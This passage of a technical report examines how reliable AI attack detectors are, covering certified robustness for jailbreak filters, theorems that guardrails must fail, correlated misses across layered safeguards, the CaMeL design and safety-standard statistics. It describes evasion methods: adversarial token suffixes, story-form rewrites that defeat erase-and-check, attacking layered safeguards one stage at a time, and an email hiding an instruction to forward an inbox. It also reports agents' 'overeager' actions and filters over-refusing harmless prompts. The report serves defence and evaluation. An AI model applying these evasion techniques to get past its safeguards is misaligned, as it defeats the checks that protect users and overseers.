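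Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of hand-written rules on some of the VTFeed files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with an edit of that size. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the Sleipnir2 test set. Compressing a program changes nearly every byte, and an attacker can often append thousands of bytes without affecting how the program runs. When Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks with no limit on edits, four made changes well beyond the certified distance. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six better than the alternatives did, but this result comes from testing and is not proven.

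### Erasing tokens from prompts

Some automated jailbreaks add a string of meaningless tokens to a harmful request, and deleting those tokens restores the request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, based a certificate on this observation, using a method called erase-and-check that works with any filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against tokens added at the end of a prompt, the method runs the filter on the whole prompt and on every version made by deleting one or more tokens from the end, up to a limit of d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version.

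The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to a request that the filter recognises, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The filter flags that version, so erase-and-check flags the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings.

The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. That detection rate was 92% on 520 requests from a public collection for Llama 2, a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a filter. It was 100% on 120 requests for DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task. With no misses in 120 tests, the miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5% at 95% confidence, and this limit applies only to requests like those tested.

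The certificate makes a large difference against the attacks it covers. Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT filter without erase-and-check, using a program that optimises the added tokens, and 12 tokens were enough to reduce the filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. No ending of up to d tokens can reduce erase-and-check's detection rate to zero.

Attackers can also insert tokens elsewhere, and the number of versions to check then grows quickly. The table gives the longest additions tested with DistilBERT.

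| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens covered | Harmless prompts passed | Time per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One block anywhere in the prompt | 30 | 98.3% | 0.3 seconds |
| Scattered through the prompt | 6 | 99.2% | 28 seconds |

A 20-token prompt has about 60,000 versions with up to six tokens missing, while a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion. Protecting even a medium-length email against six scattered tokens is therefore impractical.

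Each extra version also adds a chance of a false alarm. The 98.3% in the table corresponds to two false alarms in 120 harmless prompts, too few to measure the rate well. If that rate held in use, the system would refuse about 17,000 of every million harmless prompts, many times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier system.

### Attacks outside the assumptions

Erase-and-check can fail when the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it. If the harmful intent is spread through a fictional scenario, deleting a few tokens leaves a shorter scenario rather than a plain request that the filter can recognise. The proof doesn't cover this case because it applies only to a recognisable request with at most d added tokens.

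*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tested six prompt defences against attacks of this kind. Its single-prompt tests ran 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models. Without a defence, four models refused all 100 and the other two complied with 24 and 56, for an average attack success rate of 13.33%. With erase-and-check, the average was 13.16%, or about one fewer success in 600 conversations, whether the method could delete a tenth of the prompt or half of it.

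The audit also covered SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that changing a few characters will break the jailbreak. A jailbreak written as a story keeps its meaning when some words are misspelt, and the average attack success rate with SmoothLLM was 15.17%. On one model, the rate rose from 24% without SmoothLLM to 38% with it. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the misspellings weakened the model's tendency to refuse, but they did not correct for making 30 such comparisons, so one or two differences of this size could be chance.

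Three models that refused every prompt without a defence had attack success rates of 1% to 11% with erase-and-check. The filter only blocks prompts, so it can't make a model answer one it would have refused. Something else must have differed between the runs, so small differences between the audit's rates mean little. The audit's main finding is better supported, because it follows from what the proofs assume. The attackers also didn't adapt to the defences, and would probably have succeeded more often if they had.

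### Certified answers can be wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, and all its answers would get certificates. A malware detector that never raises an alarm would likewise be perfectly robust, but it would detect no malware.

An attacked input can have a certificate too. Suppose a certificate covers changes up to a distance of 1, and an attacker moves a malicious image a distance of 3, well into the region that the classifier labels harmless. The altered image may then receive a certificate that every image within 1 of it is also labelled harmless. Someone who sees only that image and its certificate cannot tell whether the image is ordinary or a successful attack. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input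 with a different label, and that this equals the distance to the nearest attack only if the input is unaltered and its label is correct.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the changes that are certain to fail and search further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry about "security theatre", in which an organisation neglects its other protections because its model is described as "guaranteed".

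The main reply is that a proof about a limited attacker still offers more than a test can. A valid certificate holds even against methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as the attacker stays within the set it covers. Defences that have only survived tests have a poor record. Huang and colleagues recall that researchers broke six of the nine defences accepted for a major 2018 machine-learning conference months before it took place. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement can help, but expect people to misunderstand it in practice.

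Much of the disagreement depends on when the operator uses the certificate. Before release, testers know that their inputs are unaltered and which labels are correct, so certified wrong answers aren't a problem. If certified accuracy is 91% at 128 bytes, an attacker who starts from files like those in the test and makes at most 128 edits can cause errors on at most 9% of them, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. After release, nobody knows whether an incoming file is unaltered, and a certificate for it is no evidence that it is safe.

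In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues try to guarantee that their system will refuse attacked images, rather than that it will label them correctly. The system refuses images with a small margin, which is the leading label's score minus the runner-up's. An attacker who can make only a small change can push an image only just past the boundary between two labels, so the wrong label will have a small margin. If a Lipschitz bound shows that the attacker's largest allowed change can shift the margin by at most 0.2, refusing every image with a margin of 0.2 or less stops every such attack that changes a correct label.

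The full guarantee requires a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs, which in practice means using a specially designed network. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate the bound separately for each image, and the estimate can be too low. On one standard image classifier, the system rejected every attack they tried within the allowed distance, but only 62% to 82% of the attacks met the conditions for a certificate.

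The method also causes false alarms, because unaltered images can have small margins too. In one experiment with a maximum distance of 0.5, the system refused 93.6% of unaltered images. Retraining the classifier on attacked images reduced this to 32.2%. With a maximum distance of 0.1 and a different network, the rate was 3.6%, equivalent to 36,000 refusals per million harmless images. The method was 9 to 20 times faster than randomized smoothing on ImageNet. The method has not solved the problem for prompts, where no comparable measure of distance captures what an attacker can do by rewording.

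### Proofs that guardrails must fail

Certificates prove that some attacks are impossible, but Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that for every finite set of guardrails there is a prompt that defeats it. Apostol Vassilev is the NIST scientist who led the taxonomy of attacks cited at the start. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in 2026.

The main version assumes an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it. Vassilev models a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

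1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A short program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order until it found such an x, and output it.
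3. That program needs only enough space to store the number n plus some fixed instructions, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. It would be a short program that outputs x, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true for infinitely many. A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible harmful prompts and that program size is practically unlimited.

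The step from this theorem to jailbreaks is weak. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. A finite filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the broader claim, since the theorem applies to it but no jailbreak can succeed. To conclude that every guardrail has a successful jailbreak, Vassilev needs a further assumption, such as that the system must also answer a wide range of legitimate requests. He argues separately that language is ambiguous enough to give attackers endless ways to hide their intent, which is plausible and fits the record of broken defences but isn't a mathematical proof.

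*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a narrower result, which takes false alarms into account, about guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a program. No such guardrail can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and let every other program run, because it would then solve a problem that provably no algorithm can solve. The result doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks all the dangerous programs along with some harmless ones. A list of banned programs can't block all the dangerous ones, because infinitely many different programs have the same dangerous behaviour.

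*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains why one exploit can prove a program unsafe but no list of passed tests can prove it safe. The argument rests on Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. This rules out a general method for all programs, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. Robustness certificates are possible because they cover one classifier and a limited set of changes to its input.

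Even if every useful guardrail has a prompt that defeats it, finding one could be easy or practically impossible. If one prompt in 10²⁰ gets through, an attacker guessing at random a billion times a second would need about 3,000 years on average to find one. A person who understands the filter, or a program that learns from failed attempts, might find one in an afternoon. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't show how to construct the prompt. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparation for recovery, so that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

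No theorem here gives that cost, so developers have to estimate it from tests such as Anthropic's bounties.

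## Combining imperfect detectors with other defences

If attackers can evade any useful detector with enough effort, an operator has to decide whether an imperfect detector is worth having and which other defences to combine it with. Security specialists disagree about how valuable a detector is if it stops 99% of attacks.

### Is a 99% filter a security fix?

Willison (2025) rejects the argument that, because no security fix is perfect, a 99% effective mitigation for prompt injection is worthwhile. His counterexample is SQL injection, which programmers prevent with parameterized queries. The website sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads that text as a command. If a programmer forgets to do this somewhere, correcting the mistake restores full protection. Willison argues that if this protection were only 99% effective,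 nothing people do online with databases would be safe. He wants a fix for prompt injection that also, "when applied correctly, works 100% of the time".

His argument is strongest when attackers can retry without penalty. If a filter misses 1% of independent attempts, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one through in 69 tries. A filter's mistakes are also harder to find than a programmer's. A programmer can find a missing parameterized query by reading the code, but nobody can list all the emails that a filter will miss.

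*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model makes no such distinction and only ever predicts the next token, according to the NCSC explanation quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. On this view, a filter should be judged by comparing the system with the filter to the same system without it.

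By that comparison, a filter that blocks 99% of attacks helps a lot. An attacker whose messages would otherwise all work now needs about 100 tries per success, which serves Vassilev's aim of making attacks cost more than they are worth. The operator can also treat each blocked attempt as a warning. If each one has a one-in-five chance of leading to a lockout, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of getting through first.

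The two positions are closer than they look. The NCSC agrees that parameterized queries solve SQL injection. It also advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Willison's standard is the right one when one successful attack does serious, permanent harm and the attacker can practise in private, as with an agent that reads confidential mail and can send messages to strangers. It also applies wherever a complete fix exists, so a company that filtered its web forms for suspicious text instead of using parameterized queries would be negligent.

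The reply holds for spam, where each miss does little harm. It also holds when an attacker must succeed many times from an account the operator can close, for example to get detailed answers to a long series of questions about making a weapon. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent of a parameterized query, because the user is entitled to give instructions and a forbidden request is also an instruction.

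### The arithmetic of layers

Operators often use several detectors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose an attack succeeds only if it gets past two detectors, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% × 1% = 0.01% of attacks, or one in 10,000, will get past both.

A common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several defences at once, can make that figure far too low. Reliability engineers describe the problem with a number β, the share of each component's failures that have a cause affecting all the others too. If each detector has a miss rate of m, then

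joint miss rate ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]²

With m = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is 11 times the rate for independent detectors, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two detectors | Three detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

When a tenth of the misses have a common cause, adding a third detector of the same kind barely lowers the joint miss rate. Halving that fraction would cut the rate for two detectors from 0.11% to 0.06%.

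Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula in terms of the correlation ρ between the two detectors' misses:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two detectors each miss 1% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, their joint miss rate is 0.11%.

Layering detectors also changes the rate of false alarms. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. If the system blocks an input when either detector flags it, it will wrongly block between 1% and 2% of harmless inputs, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. If it blocks an input only when both detectors flag it, and their errors are independent, it will wrongly block just 0.01%. But if each detector misses 1% of attacks, the second system will let through nearly 2% of them, because an attack gets through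 when either detector misses it.

### Why detectors miss the same attacks

Developers often train detectors on the same public collections of attacks, so none of those detectors learns from types of attack missing from the collections. Detectors trained on labels copied from the same older detector can also share its errors.

Detectors that share no training data or code can still fail together, because some attacks are hard for any detector. Suppose 2% of attacks closely resemble ordinary messages, and each of two detectors independently misses a random half of these but catches every other attack. Each detector then has a miss rate of 1%. Both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, so the joint miss rate is 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

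An attacker has good reason to search for these shared weaknesses. Even detectors with unrelated weaknesses give less protection against such a search than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If an attack has 10,000 versions and two independent detectors each miss a random 1% of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets past both.

An attacker who can tell which detector blocked an attempt can get past both in far fewer tries. If one detector checks the message and the other checks the attached file, the attacker can work on each part separately. Finding wording that passes takes about 100 tries, and finding a file that passes takes another 100. Changing both at random would take about 10,000 tries instead of 200. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who used this method to defeat a series of language-model safeguards one stage at a time.

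### Separately written programs

The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the answer most of the programs give. This is meant to protect against programming mistakes, on the assumption that different teams will make different ones.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and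 compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more failed.

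The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Similar education does not explain the overlap well, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. They also thought that their specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment, was not to blame. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students had named much the same parts as difficult.

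Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one small program, and they had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

A repetition with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

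Majority voting among three programs still cut failures to about a third. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Of all possible groups, 68% never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

### Why a clean test does not establish independence

Independence is harder to check when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, who calculated that aircraft software could need a million years of testing, give an example in which each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint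 failure rate by a factor of 1,000.

The same problem applies to detectors. If two detectors each miss one attack in 10,000 and their misses are assumed to be independent, their joint miss rate is one in 100 million. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would need to run 300 million independent attacks without both detectors missing the same one. That test would measure the joint miss rate directly, so assuming independence would save no work. It is also impractical, because nobody has 300 million independent attacks.

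### Shared misses among language-model safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents fail together. The checks were a set of 174 hand-written rules and four language models acting as judges. Each check decided whether to block proposed actions, such as deleting a database. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates separately | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
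| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Under the study's stricter count of misses, two judges performed like 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge like 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. The rules' misses probably overlapped less with the judges' because the rules match patterns in the text of an action and use no language model.

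A check's own miss rate was also a poor predictor of how much it added to a combination. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they stopped nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

Yang also found that some conclusions depended on whether actions passed to a human reviewer counted as caught. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if they did and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure holds only if the reviewer has time to check every action passed on and always decides correctly.

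There are reasons to be cautious about the good result for rules plus a judge. The joint miss rate is based on seven misses, and a planned statistical test did not establish that the two detectors' errors were independent. On a separate set of mostly cloud-computing actions, the rules missed 53%. The evaluation also did not include an adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

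Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, against adaptive attackers. Their main attack repeatedly rearranged the sentences surrounding each of 100 harmful requests to find a version that worked. It succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time against the best one, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. Against the other six, it succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time.

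The researchers then attacked the six safeguards together, and 57% of attacks succeeded. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14%. Even counting only the requests that had defeated every safeguard separately would have predicted 47%. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures arose because the model answered some requests more easily than others. Two runs of the attack without any safeguard tended to succeed on the same requests, and no pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than those two runs did. These differences between requests explained 71% of the association among the six weak safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama 2. The experiment therefore shows that the combined protection was much worse than multiplying the individual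 failure rates would suggest, but it does not show that the safeguards share a particular flaw. Results could differ for current models with stronger safeguards.

All seven layers together also refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the model alone. On another set of harmless prompts, they refused 398 of 400. The attack succeeded 3% of the time against the best safeguard and 2% against all seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second kind of attack got past the best safeguard 19% of the time, so that safeguard's failure rate depended on the attack.

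### Reducing the harm of a miss

Detectors reduce the number of successful attacks, and other controls limit what a successful attack can do, even when no detector catches it. The NCSC warns that the worst outcome of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises restricting which internal systems a model can reach and which actions it can trigger.

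Suppose an agent that pays invoices receives 100 malicious ones a year, and its detector misses ten. If each miss leads to a $50,000 payment to a criminal, the yearly loss is $500,000. Now suppose the agent can pay only suppliers on a list it cannot change. A malicious invoice might still trigger a payment to the wrong supplier, which costs perhaps $500 in staff time to recover. The yearly loss falls to $5,000. To get the same reduction by improving the detector alone, the company would have to cut the detector's miss rate from 10% to 0.1%.

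Such a limit is less likely to fail for the same reason as the detector, because ordinary program code enforces it without interpreting the invoice. Wording that fools both the detector and the agent can't add a supplier to the list. But broad permissions leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which reviews a design described below, notes that an agent allowed to send email can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

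Making actions reversible gives people time to correct a detector's miss. A company can hold payments for a day or keep deleted files for a month. This helps only if someone notices the miss within that time, and it can't undo some harms, such as a stranger reading a confidential document.

Anthropic reports that the automatic approval mode of its coding agent catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviours (those in which the agent goes further than it should) before they take effect. About 17% therefore get through, though this figure does not measure how well the mode detects prompt injections. If a second check of the same quality were independent, about 3% would get past both. If the two checks' errors overlapped as much as those of a pair of judges in Yang's study that was worth only 1.3 independent layers, about 10% would. Anthropic concludes that model-level protection "can't stand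 alone".

### A guarantee that does not rest on detection

Separating instructions from data comes closest to what Willison is asking for. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, proposed a system for this called CaMeL. It does not try to recognise malicious text. According to the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, the system works as follows:

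1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second language model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the values that the plan needs.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in code checks these labels and allows or refuses the action.

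Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email, and that email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email.

An attacker who controls the email could still replace Anna's address with his own. The plan would be unchanged, but the report would go to the wrong person. The system therefore needs labels as well as a fixed plan. A policy can then block the report from being sent to an address that came from an email, unless the address's owner already has permission to read the report.

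The guarantee covers only the actions that the policies govern. A malicious email can still cause the second model to extract a false date or write a misleading summary. A policy that lets anyone read the report would allow the theft, and a bug in the interpreter could remove the protection entirely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make plans hard to analyse in advance and rule out strong guarantees about where information goes. As with parameterized queries, protection depends on applying the method correctly, but this method has many more parts that must be correct.

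The design also makes an agent less useful. If the user writes "do whatever Anna's email asks", the necessary steps are in an email that the planning model is not allowed to read. An agent repairing software has a similar problem when its next step depends on an unfamiliar error message. The user can approve such steps one at a time, but this removes much of the convenience. Strict policies will also block some legitimate actions, and these blocks are false alarms even though no detector raised them. The Record reports that the NCSC mentioned one proposed defence whose author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

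The loss is smallest for tasks whose steps are known in advance, such as paying approved invoices or filing attachments. It is greatest for open-ended assistants, which must choose their next step based on what they have just read. Operators who want that flexibility must still rely on detectors and on tight limits on what the assistant can access.

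## What standards and certification schemes require

Standards and certification schemes give operators some evidence, independent of the vendor, that a detector works. A pass can mean very different things, depending on which error the scheme measures, what figure it requires, how many tests support that figure, and whether the testing includes attacks on the system.

### Safety integrity levels

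IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from physical hazards, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. If a function is needed no more than once a year, its level depends on the probability that it fails dangerously when needed. If it is needed more often or runs continuously, its level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

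Annex D of the standard's Part 7 lists how much failure-free experience would qualify existing software for each level. The table gives the figures as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% / 99% confidence | Failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% / 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
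| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

The paper prints 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a misprint, because higher confidence cannot require fewer hours, so the table gives 4.6 million instead. The figures are from the second edition of the standard (2010). A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on the new Part 7, which revises Annex D, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

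Most security detectors would fall on the per-hour side of the table, where even SIL 1 is hard to meet. Suppose an email filter receives ten attacks an hour and misses 1 in 1,000. On average it fails once every 100 hours, which is 1,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. It would need a miss rate below 1 in a million to reach SIL 1.

### When operating experience counts

Annex D is guidance, not a requirement, and its test counts are debatable. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give counts that are a tenth of Annex D's at each level, because they test against the loosest failure rate in each band, while Annex D uses the strictest.

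Whether a product passes can depend on how many failure-free hours are required. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has records of about 100 million hours without a failure. By their count, 30 million hours would support SIL 3 at 95% confidence, but the figure in Annex D is 300 million. The smaller number is enough to show that the failure rate is no higher than the upper limit of the SIL 3 band, while the larger one shows that it is no higher than the lower limit.

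Ladkin and Littlewood would not let the developer pass on the hours alone. They set three conditions for using the statistics:

1. The software's operation must fit the mathematical model, in which each run is independent of earlier ones.
2. The records must contain every failure and no false reports of failure.
3. Future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

An operating system is unlikely to meet the third condition. A single "input" is everything that happens between start-up and shut-down, including the timing of each event, and the same sequence will probably never occur twice.

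Similar inputs do not guarantee that old records will predict a program's failure rate. In some programs, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that stops them doing their normal job. If the old records never contain this combination but the new users occasionally enter it, the program will fail at a rate the records could not predict. Users may also be unaware of what the software depends on. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

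An attacker makes both problems worse. Ladkin and Littlewood note that an insider who knew how to trigger the maintenance mode could keep the software out of action almost continually. A detector's records also tend to fail the second condition, because a missed attack raises no alarm.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* goes further and rejects failure rates for most software. One of its examples is a program whose counter can't exceed 65,535, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

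The paper accepts that the statistics may suit a simple safety interlock that keeps no record of earlier inputs. A detector that scores each message separately is fairly close to this exception, but an AI agent with a memory is much further from it. Irarrázaval's email agent, for example, grew more suspicious as the attacks accumulated, so its later results were not independent of its earlier ones.

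### Can good practice earn a failure rate?

Under IEC 61508, developers follow the methods that the standard recommends for the safety integrity level they want. The standard does not require them to demonstrate their software's failure rate, according to Ladkin and Littlewood, who knew of very few cases in which anyone had done so adequately.

The draft of the new Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. These failures come from design mistakes, not worn-out parts. But if a developer meets all the standard's requirements, the draft allows a claim that the target failure rate "can be considered to be achieved".

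Littlewood and Strigini objected to this kind of reasoning in 2011. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what a developer could claim after following the recommended practices. They also saw little hard evidence of how well the practices worked. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that developers had "proved" turned out to be false.

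Their more fundamental objection is that following good practice does not show that a program with faults fails less than once in 100,000 demands. Most recommended practices aim to prevent or remove faults, so following them may justify some confidence that a program has none. A machine-learning detector certainly makes mistakes, however, and a well-run training process cannot establish how often.

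DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, specifies development practices for each level of criticality but warns against using those levels as failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* defends this approach, citing nearly 30 years in which no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. The paper recommends more use of formal methods, which check programs by mathematical proof. One of its two authors works for a company that makes a formal-methods tool.

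The record, though impressive, does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours for any particular system. The paper counts 27,012 commercial jets in service. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, as in Rushby's example, the fleet would take about 37 years to accumulate the three billion failure-free hours needed to claim that rate with 95% confidence. Those hours would also be spread across many programs.

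The record also leaves out mistakes in the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe because they let the software push the nose down after a single sensor had failed. Similarly, a detector can accurately enforce a policy that doesn't forbid something dangerous.

Littlewood and Strigini answer that without probabilities nobody can settle which practices give better assurance, and they worry that compliance-based schemes give developers little reason to find out. Their argument is the stronger one for detectors, because a developer can measure the miss rate on known attacks directly and should not replace that measurement with a description of the training process. Good practice is still useful for problems that such a test would not reveal, including tampering with the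 training data.

A stricter target does not help if nobody can check whether a system meets it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for an earlier British reactor, Sizewell B. For a single system, the IEC draft does not accept targets below one failure in 100,000 demands, or 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which it describes as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

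The IEC 61508 draft requires developers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to other standards for security requirements. It also covers only some kinds of AI. The draft sorts software into technology classes, applies fully to the first, and requires compliance with an additional specification for the second. It mentions a third class only to explain that safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware running that software.

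### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation links the permitted failure rate to the harm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, gives these average limits:

| Severity | Example of harm | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Physical distress to passengers, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
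| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The limits are approximate. For the two more serious categories, a calculated rate up to three times the limit would generally be acceptable under the guidance. Setting limits by severity would also suit an email filter, where invoice fraud needs a much lower miss rate than spam.

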